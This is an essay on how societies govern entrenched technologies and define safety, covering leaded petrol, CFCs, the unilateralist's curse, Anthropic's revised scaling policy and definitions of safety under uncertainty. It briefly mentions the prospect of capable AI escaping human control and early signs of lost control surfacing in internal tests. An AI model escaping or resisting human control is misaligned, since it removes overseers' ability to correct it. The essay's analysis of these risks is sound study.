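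Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and public health experts objected to leaded gasoline from the start. In October 1924, five men died and dozens fell ill after making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales in 1925, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. The committee had about seven months, in which it examined 252 men, many of whom drove vehicles or worked in garages. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that years of wider use might cause harm that so short a study could not detect, and asked for more publicly funded research.

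The government left that research to the industry. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont, and for about forty years he was the leading authority on lead in the human body. He held that everyone naturally carries some lead, that the body removes lead about as fast as it absorbs it, and that lead harms nobody below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now follow up any child with more than 3.5. Kehoe had estimated the natural level by testing Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes.

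The challenge came from outside the field, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had built an exceptionally clean laboratory to measure the age of the Earth from traces of lead. In 1965 he argued that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) attributes delays of this kind partly to "misplaced certainty about the absence of harm". For lead, this certainty rested on research that few independent scientists had the money or equipment to check.

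By then the oil and car industries had built refineries and high-compression engines around leaded fuel. They split after the Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants. Car makers planned to meet the limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol. Ethyl fought the first federal limits on lead in petrol in court and lost in 1976. From 1976 to 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

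### Why many actors are harder to steer than one

A single owner can end a technology with one decision, but a technology sold by many companies is harder to stop. If ten companies sell the same harmful product and one withdraws it, that company loses all its sales of it, and its customers can buy from the other nine, so the harm may hardly fall. Each company might prefer that all ten stop and still have good reason not to be the first to stop.

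Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when several actors can each take a harmful action alone, one of them may well take it even if nobody is selfish. Suppose that ten laboratories could each publish a discovery that would do more harm than good. Each laboratory cares only about the common good, but has an independent 5% chance of misjudging the matter and publishing. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes and causes the harm. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to about 64%. In general, if each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

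The formula assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all ten laboratories rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody publishes falls from 40% towards 5%. The chance can also rise above 40% if laboratories react to each other, because one that sees a rival about to publish may stop being careful.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other settlers could have done the same, but it took only one who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. They recommend that people in this position demand more evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With four decision-makers,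 each should act only if the estimate exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the likely error.

Agreements also become harder to reach as more parties have to sign. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each government has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails about 40% of the time. Having many actors therefore makes a harmful act more likely and a joint decision to prevent it less likely. Acting alone can still be valuable, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues. For example, a scientist who publishes a warning that colleagues want to keep quiet is acting alone, and in the model this is an error only if the warning does more harm than good.

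### What is entrenched in AI

A single AI model is fairly easy to replace. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within a day, and many business customers can switch to a competitor's model with modest changes to their software. But once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), nobody can withdraw it.

Reliance on AI in general is much harder to undo than reliance on one model. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and METR found that many programmers will no longer work without AI. A government that found a serious fault in one model could probably have it removed without much disruption, but if the fault came from how developers train all such models, removing them would disrupt users in almost every trade.

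The investment is also very large. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November 2026 that data centre construction in the United States was set to be among the country's largest peacetime investment booms. Data centres can run either cautious or reckless designs, so this spending does not tie anyone to a particular model, but it does create pressure to use them fully. Something like Collingridge's hedging circle could form if companies build for the highest forecast of demand, add AI to more products to fill the capacity, and then take the growth in use as proof that they need more.

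Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock market listing ever. The sale raised about $81 billion, and the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. Many more people now stand to lose money if Anthropic slows down. These shareholders can't outvote its managers, because the founders and a trust hold almost all the voting power, but a falling share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and keep staff.

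Governments compete as well. Since November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that declining to build AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei runs Anthropic and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a government with no financial stake in AI companies can hold the same fear. A government that believes AI will decide military and economic strength will hesitate to accept a pause unless it can check that its rivals have paused too.

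### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition can weaken a safety commitment, as Anthropic's safety policy shows. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would add stricter safeguards before going further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote the company's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. This implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not provide that protection. A footnote allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

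On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally. The company reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. One executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

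Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that the old policy might have required at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably impossible for one company to achieve alone.

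Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though the delay lasts only as long as the lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched them. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards and allowed it to relax them if others were lax. Now it starts from looser safeguards and tightens them if others are strict or far behind. In a close race where no developer trusts another's safeguards, neither condition for a delay is met.

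Critics called this a broken promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that a new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot and that escape clauses had been part of the idea from early on. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had given up on hard commitments, but he thought saying so openly was more honest than silently breaking them later.

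Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, see another drawback, because a real pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have pushed governments to act. They still view the new policy fairly favourably, partly because the old one gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone.

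The harshest criticism came the day before the listing. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is a poor description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained in public. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's defence is that others would race anyway, and every competitor can say the same.

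Later events suggest that the developers had more freedom than this defence implies. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that major developers backed the call, while policymakers struggled to agree on a response. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company did so despite having strong competitors and new shareholders. But a company can still train new models and use them internally during a release pause, and Anthropic can end this one whenever it likes. It can change its safety policy just as easily, and had already revised it four more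 times between February and July.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs were already entrenched when Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974. They cooled refrigerators and cars, propelled aerosol sprays, formed the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaned electronic parts. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the science and stopped most of its work on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely.

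Scientists found the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1988, after further evidence, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

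It helped that governments had to win over only a small group of large chemical companies, which expected to sell the substitutes themselves. Some substitutes already existed in 1987, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing the others. Because the substitutes were cheap, people could keep their refrigerators. However, several of the new chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those as well.

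Satellite images made the ozone hole visible to people who knew no chemistry, and government scientists in several countries could measure it without asking DuPont for data. Monitoring also made violations of the CFC ban hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

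The negotiators also dealt with the problem of many actors. The treaty could take effect once eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no single government had a veto. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out no longer brought an easy advantage. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money towards the cost of switching.

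Having few producers and available substitutes is not enough to ensure a quick change of course. Only a few companies made tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, and refiners knew other ways to prevent knock, yet it stayed in use for most of a century. For decades, independent scientists had no signal of its harm that they could see and measure. Even a quick change of course can come late for the people or places affected. CFCs last so long in the air that scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

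### Does AI meet these conditions?

AI partly meets the first condition. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. But the group of AI developers is less settled than the CFC industry was. Amodei (2026) already refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers in the United States, Europe and China also publish model weights that others can copy and modify.

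For some uses, such as sorting a company's invoices, a weaker or more restricted model may be an adequate substitute for the most capable one. But frontier AI in general has no obvious safer substitute, as CFCs did. Chemists could make refrigerants that kept food cold without the same damage to ozone, whereas the ability people pay for in AI is often the same one that causes concern. For example, a model that is good at finding faults in software can help engineers repair them, but it can also help criminals exploit them.

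Some harms from AI, such as fraud or cyberattacks, are easy to observe and could prompt action much as boiler explosions did. But early signs that developers might lose control of a highly capable system would probably appear in a company's internal tests, which outsiders cannot see without permission, and experts would disagree about what they meant. Scientists can detect a banned CFC from across an ocean by sampling the air, but a government that agreed to a pause would currently have no comparable way to tell what a distant data centre was training.

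## What does "safe" mean when the effects are not yet known?

Thomas Midgley's CFCs passed the safety tests that chemists thought to run in 1930, but in 1974 Molina and Rowland showed that the chemicals could destroy ozone. Whether CFCs had never been safe, or had been safe by the standards of the time, depends on what "safe" means. A government that has to approve a technology before it knows the effects needs a definition it can use at that point.

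### The definition in technical standards

Technical standards usually define safety through risk. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish *Safety aspects*, a guide for the committees that write such standards. Its third edition (2014) defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The first edition's definition, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", means nearly the same, because the guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

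Under this guide, a manufacturer of stepladders would work out who will use a ladder and how they might misuse it, list the hazards, and estimate how likely and how serious the injuries would be. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the design and estimates the risk again. The method suits ladders because falls from them have long been a familiar hazard and hospitals keep records of the injuries.

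With a new technology, it may be impossible to list all the hazards, estimate their probabilities or find a level of risk that society accepts. The method therefore needs risk in the strict sense and gives doubtful answers under uncertainty, ambiguity or ignorance. The guide also explains "safe" as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". By that explanation, CFCs were safe until scientists recognized the danger to the ozone layer in 1974. The formal definition does not mention recognition, so under it CFCs were never safe, because the danger already existed.

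ISO/IEC advises avoiding the word where possible and writing "protective helmet", for example, instead of "safety helmet". Courts and regulators cannot always avoid it. In 1980 the US Supreme Court considered a stricter limit on benzene in workplaces. The leading opinion held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that the regulator had to show a significant risk under the old limit before tightening it. Showing a significant risk may be hard for a regulator that cannot yet measure the danger.

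### Absolute and relative safety

*Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (Möller, Hansson and Peterson, 2006) distinguishes absolute safety, in which the risk of a given harm is zero, from relative safety, in which the risk is low enough. Almost nothing is absolutely safe, so people nearly always mean relative safety. This causes confusion when an engineer calls a bridge safe in the relative sense and the public thinks it cannot fall down.

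Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, prefers to define safety absolutely, as freedom from the losses that the people affected by a system want to avoid. Engineers can then measure how close a system comes to that ideal. Leveson objects to building "acceptable" or "as low as reasonably practicable" into the definition because the owner who profits from a plant and the neighbour it might injure will disagree about what is reasonable. Most people would not call a bank account secure if thieves broke into it, even at a rate judged acceptable.

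An absolute definition of safety makes it harder to hide a value judgement inside a technical word, but someone must still make a value judgement about how far from the ideal a system can be and still operate. Leveson accepts this and adds that scientists cannot answer "how safe is safe enough" as scientists, because the answer depends on what people value.

### Objective, subjective and intersubjective safety

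Something is subjectively safe if a person believes it is safe, and objectively safe if it is safe regardless of what anyone believes. To Midgley's audience in 1930, CFCs were subjectively safe. Objective safety seems the better goal, but nobody has direct access to it. Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that every evaluation of risk in a system of people and machines is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge.

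Möller, Hansson and Peterson therefore propose an intersubjective concept of safety. A judgement of safety should rest on the best expert estimates available and on a ranking of harms that most people would share. Such a judgement can still prove wrong, but it does not depend on one person's feelings, and others can check the reasons for it.

The history of leaded petrol shows a limit of this proposal. In 1950, the best expert judgement was that ordinary exposure to lead was safe, but that judgement came largely from Robert Kehoe and his industry-funded laboratory. An intersubjective judgement is only as good as the community that makes it, and experts may agree for bad reasons when one company pays for most of the research.

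### Harm, probability and epistemic uncertainty

In the three philosophers' analysis, safety decreases as the possible harm becomes more severe or more probable, and as epistemic uncertainty grows. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that could in principle be reduced by learning more. Their analysis differs from the standards definition mainly by including it.

Möller describes a traveller in the jungle who comes to an old wooden bridge. People from the nearest village say that such a bridge has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. At another bridge, a team of scientists inspects the structure and puts the chance at 1 in 5,000. The traveller might reasonably feel safer on the second bridge, despite the higher stated probability, because the scientists' estimate is much more reliable.

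Some decision theorists would reply that this example needs only probability. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 10% chance that the villagers are badly mistaken, and that if they are, the bridge would break 1 time in 100. The overall chance of it breaking is then 0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100, or about 1 in 900, which is more than five times the scientists' figure. The second bridge is safer because it is less likely to break, given everything the traveller believes.

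This reply works when people can put sensible numbers on their own doubts, but it is less convincing when they can't. A chemist in 1930 could have assigned a 5% chance to "something nobody has thought of", and a colleague could have said 0.1% or 30% with as much justification. Keeping uncertainty separate at least lets an expert report that a low estimate rests on very little evidence. But there is no agreed way to combine the three dimensions. If one reactor has a lower estimated probability of an accident and another has a longer operating record, the definition alone does not settle which is safer.

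### Why control is not a separate dimension

People tend to feel safer when they are in control. Drivers, for example, often feel safer than passengers. Möller, Hansson and Peterson considered making control a fourth dimension of safety but decided against it. They give the example of two nuclear plants, one run by hand by poorly trained staff and the other almost fully automatic. The automatic plant is safer, even though people control it less. Excellent staff might not change this, because machines can make some adjustments faster than any human. In their view, control affects safety only by changing the probability or severity of harm, and it can raise or lower either one.

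A system can be unsafe even when its operators have a switch to turn it off, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The aircraft's software pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that it was close to stalling. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, wrong sensor readings set off the software, and the pilots could not recover, although they had a switch that turned the system off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

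Unforeseen failures are a harder test. Suppose two chemical plants have the same estimated probability and severity of accidents, but only one has staff who can shut it down at any moment. That plant seems safer. Möller and his colleagues could answer that if the shutdown works, accidents there will be less severe, so the estimates cannot be equal. ISO/IEC similarly count the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm as part of its probability.

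For known hazards that answer is sufficient. But an estimate cannot include the benefit of a shutdown against unknown failures, because nobody knows which of them it would stop. What Collingridge called "corrigibility", or correctability, is valuable because it limits the damage from a mistake before anyone knows what the mistake is. Leaving control out of the definition is still defensible, since this benefit can count as protection against epistemic uncertainty. But inspectors with poor estimates still have good reason to ask about control, because they can test a shutdown against at least some failures, while they can only guess the probability of an unknown one.

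### Hansson's four design practices

Engineers were protecting against the unknown long before philosophers analysed their methods. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes four of these methods that are common to many fields.

With inherently safe design, engineers remove a hazard instead of containing it. For example, they use fireproof materials rather than keeping flammable ones cool. With self-shutdown, which Hansson calls negative feedback, a system stops itself or releases pressure when something fails. A dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. A safety valve lets steam out of a boiler, but only if nobody holds it shut, as the steamboats showed.

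Safety factors add spare strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load engineers expect. Hansson lists five things this spare strength is meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers could in principle use statistics to calculate the probability of the first two, but they cannot use a theory to calculate the chance that the theory itself is wrong.

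Even the statistics can be unreliable for the rare, extreme cases that matter most. Suppose tests show that steel bars have an average strength of 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. An engineer might assume that strengths follow the normal bell curve, or a similar curve called the lognormal. Both give nearly the same share of bars weaker than 90, about 31% and 33%. For bars weaker than 50, however, the normal curve gives about 6 in 1,000, some eighteen times the lognormal's figure of about 3 in 10,000. Engineers would have to test thousands of bars to tell which curve is right. With a generous safety factor, the choice of curve matters less.

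The steamboat inspectors' pressure test relied on the same idea, since a boiler that passed was stronger than it needed to be on the day of the test. But a safety factor usually protects against only one kind of failure. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could have withstood a much stronger steady wind than the one that destroyed it in November 1940. That wind made the deck twist until it broke, a kind of failure its designers had not considered.

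Independent barriers protect against a wider range of surprises, because each one works even if engineers do not know why the previous one failed. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. Hansson writes that, by the usual probability calculations, not all of these barriers would be necessary. But if the copper corrodes for a reason the calculations left out, the clay and rock may still hold back the waste.

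The barriers must be independent. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 100 for unrelated reasons, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if a single event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 can disable all of them, the combined chance is at least 1 in 1,000. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, several layers of protection failed on the same afternoon when an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators.

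### The unsinkable ship

The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen compartments, and the ship could float with four of them flooded. Many people therefore thought it was practically unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. British regulators had written the lifeboat rules in 1894 without anticipating ships of its size, and those rules required even fewer. In April 1912 an iceberg opened more than four compartments, and about 1,500 people died.

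Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a probability analysis, the chance of sinking is extremely low, so lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. The same money would save far more people elsewhere, so an economist who trusts the analysis should recommend leaving the lifeboats out.

Hansson thinks a good engineer should put lifeboats on a ship, because the calculations may be wrong and that would be disastrous. This is persuasive for lifeboats, which are cheap compared with a ship. But the same reasoning would justify a second set of lifeboats in case the first failed, and then a third, so it doesn't work as a general rule. To decide how much protection is enough, the engineer needs some idea of how much a possible mistake adds to the risk.

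### The arithmetic of a mistaken analysis

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the analysis is sound. The overall probability has to include the case where it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is actually one in a thousand. The possibility that the analysis is right contributes 0.99 in a million, and the possibility that it is wrong contributes 10 in a million, so the total risk is about 11 in a million. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the chance of a mistake. The table shows how the result changes when each number changes.

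| Stated risk | Chance the analysis is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |

Checking the risk analysis more thoroughly helps a good deal, and so does a design that would limit the danger if the analysis failed. Making the stated risk a thousand times smaller hardly helps.

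We can apply the formula to the imaginary ship to see what Hansson's engineer has to believe. Suppose lifeboats cost $10 million over the ship's life and would save 1,000 people if it sank. If the chance of sinking is 1 in 100,000, as the analysis states, the lifeboats cost $1 billion per life saved. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and the ship would then have a 1 in 10 chance of sinking, the cost falls to about $10 million per life, which US agencies would generally consider worth paying. If the chance of a mistake is only 0.1%, the cost is about $90 million per life. The case for lifeboats is therefore less obvious than Hansson suggests, and depends on how often careful analyses are wrong.

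Ord and colleagues collected some evidence on error rates in other fields. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though they know that lives depend on their calculations. Neither estimate directly measures mistakes in risk assessments, but they make it hard to believe that an untested analysis has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

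An analysis can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced data in imperial units and another read it as metric. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. He could not include heat from radioactive decay because nobody had discovered it yet.

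### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders, machines that smash subatomic particles together. Some people feared that a collider might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Before one American collider opened in 2000, physicists calculated that the chance of the strange-matter disaster was below 2 in a billion per year. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the stars have survived. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times larger than the stated risk.

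The argument had a flaw. Only people on a planet that survived can ask whether it did, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. They corrected for the flaw using other evidence and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

The mistake supports Ord and colleagues' warning that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments. But the conclusion survived the correction, which suggests a reply to them, that the risk may be tiny even when the analysis is wrong. The chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed is the hardest number in the formula to know. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues calculated that this chance would have to be below 0.15%, even if society accepted 1,000 expected deaths and the safety analysis had only a 1 in 10,000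 chance of being flawed. They thought nobody should assume so low a figure without an argument. Many physicists would say the lack of any plausible mechanism for disaster is such an argument.

Ever smaller estimates from the same analysis do not settle the dispute. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the Geneva collider's safety, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, but the chance of an error in the reasoning is far larger than that. An analysis that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings offers a better defence, because each of its arguments still applies if the one before it fails. They argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate at once; that black holes which did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, which would let cosmic-ray evidence rule out danger; and that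 even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

Ord and colleagues argue that treating a small chance of error as cause for alarm does not rule out everyday actions such as dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same worry about tiny probabilities in the case of AI and replies that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are very far from tiny, though this does not show that those probabilities are right.

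### What a record of safe operation adds

The same arithmetic applies on a smaller scale to passenger aircraft, because nobody can fly enough test flights to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a new aircraft type with that claimed rate per flight. If an assessor is 99% confident in the claim, and sure that the true rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, they can conclude only that the risk on the next flight is below about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed figure.

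Accident-free flights reduce the doubt slowly. An aircraft that failed on 1 flight in 10 would almost certainly have an accident within 1,000 flights, but one that failed on 1 in 1,000 would have a 37% chance of completing them all safely. A clean record rules out high failure rates long before lower ones. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who starts with 80% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free flights to justify a bound of 1 in 10,000.

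This reasoning works only if the later flights resemble the earlier ones and people notice any harm. Millions of refrigerators ran for decades without apparent trouble, but that record was no evidence about their effect on the ozone layer, because nobody was measuring it.

### Safety as the ability to succeed

The definitions above all describe safety as the absence of something bad. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this usual view Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. He proposes Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right.

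If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators normally study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Yet the successes usually depend on people who adjust to missing staff, faulty equipment or an unusual patient. *Safe in an unsafe world* argues for studying everyday work because organisations that only respond to failures run a significant risk of lagging behind events. The idea is attractive when the hazards are unknown, because people who are good at adapting may cope with a problem that nobody anticipated.

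Leveson rejects both the description and the remedy. For at least 70 years, engineers have tried to prevent accidents before they happen, so Leveson considers Safety-I a straw man. "Goes right" has no clear meaning, and more successes do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. A factory can meet its production target more often while more of its workers develop repetitive strain injuries. An airline can run more flights on time without making a crash any less likely. Leveson thinks that organisations with many accidents often concentrate on getting the job done.

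Leveson offers the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme as a counterexample to Hollnagel. The navy had been losing a submarine every two or three years in peacetime when the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963. It then created SUBSAFE, which used strict certification and audits to address a single hazard, the inability to control flooding and recover from it. By 2020 the navy had lost no submarine in the programme. It could define the hazard without listing every cause, since a crew has to recover whether the water enters through a bad weld or a broken pipe.

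Leveson has the better argument about how to define safety. Every CFC refrigerator that kept food cold for 20 years was a success by its owner's standards, but it also contributed to the damage to the ozone layer. Anyone counting successes would have concluded that the technology was becoming safer as it became more dangerous. Hollnagel's advice to study how people adapt can still be useful. Leveson agrees that resilience matters, but thinks engineers must build it into the whole system and not leave it to the operators. Leveson's method also has a gap, because it starts with the losses people want to avoid, and in 1930 nobody would have listed the loss of the ozone layer.

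### Safety in machine learning, as of 2016

Kush Varshney of IBM brought the philosophers' definition into AI research in 2016 with *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, which defined safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Only sufficiently severe outcomes count as harmful, so a bad film recommendation is not a safety problem.

Varshney used the definition to criticise the way developers usually trained models. They chose the model with the smallest average error on a set of examples, and expected it to do about as well on new cases from the same source. But the new cases may come from a different source, or be of a kind that was rare in the training data. Suppose 20 of 10,000 patients in the data have a rare disease. A model that misjudges all 20 and nobody else has an average error of only 0.2%, which does not reflect the risk to patients with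 that disease.

Some remedies follow from Hansson's practices. Developers could remove a hazard by using models simple enough for people to understand, or by leaving out data with no causal connection to the result. They could add a safety reserve by minimising the worst error across plausible conditions instead of the average error. They could also design a model to withhold an answer and pass the case to a person when its confidence was low, though Varshney warned that a model's confidence means little in regions with no training data. Varshney listed procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and warnings, in place of independent barriers.

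Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) extended the analysis to surgical robots and self-driving cars in a longer paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. They noted that such machines can produce so many outcomes that listing them is nearly impossible, let alone quantifying the harm from each. The standards method would therefore get stuck at its first steps.

These papers date from a time when developers trained most models for a single task. Varshney could separate uses with serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, from those with minor ones, such as choosing a news story for a web page. A frontier model today may help with both a diagnosis and a birthday poem, so its developer cannot put it in either group. Developers also did not follow the advice to use simple, readable models, because much larger networks proved far more capable. The definition remains more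 useful than the remedies, because a model's average performance can still differ from its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

### When to stop reducing uncertainty

One objection to this definition is that "reduce uncertainty" has no stopping point. Researchers can always do another study, and under ignorance they cannot tell how much they have left to learn. A company that wanted to delay a competitor's product, or an official who feared blame, could always ask for more evidence. Hansson concedes part of this by saying that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, an aim of knowledge and not of practice. It is valuable because people can use what they learn to make better decisions.

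That concession also suggests the best reply, which is to stop when further study is no longer worth the effort. Ord and colleagues' formula shows how this could work. In the example with a total risk of 11 in a million, suppose a second team assesses the danger by an independent method that also has a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that both analyses are flawed is then 1 in 10,000. If the danger in that case is one in a thousand, the total risk falls to 1.1 in a million. A third independent analysis would lower it only to about 1.001 in a million. If society tolerates a risk of 2 in a million, the second analysis is worth doing and the third is not. Whether people should use the technology before the second analysis is finished is a separate question, about precaution.

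Two teams often share data, training and assumptions, so a second opinion removes less doubt than this calculation implies. With a very new technology, nobody may know how much harm could follow if the analysis is wrong. Deciding when to stop then means judging how much unexplained danger people should accept in return for the benefits. The older definition requires a similar judgement, because "reduce risk" has no stopping point either until society decides what is tolerable. Where more study cannot shrink the doubt, engineers can still limit the harm from being wrong, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship they expect never to sink.

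## What is supposed to be safe in the case of AI, and is safe the same as good?

In AI, people apply the word "safe" to a trained model, to that model in use, to the company that made it, and to a whole society living with AI. Some recent disputes about AI safety arose partly because people meant different things by the word.

### A model, its use, its maker and the society around it

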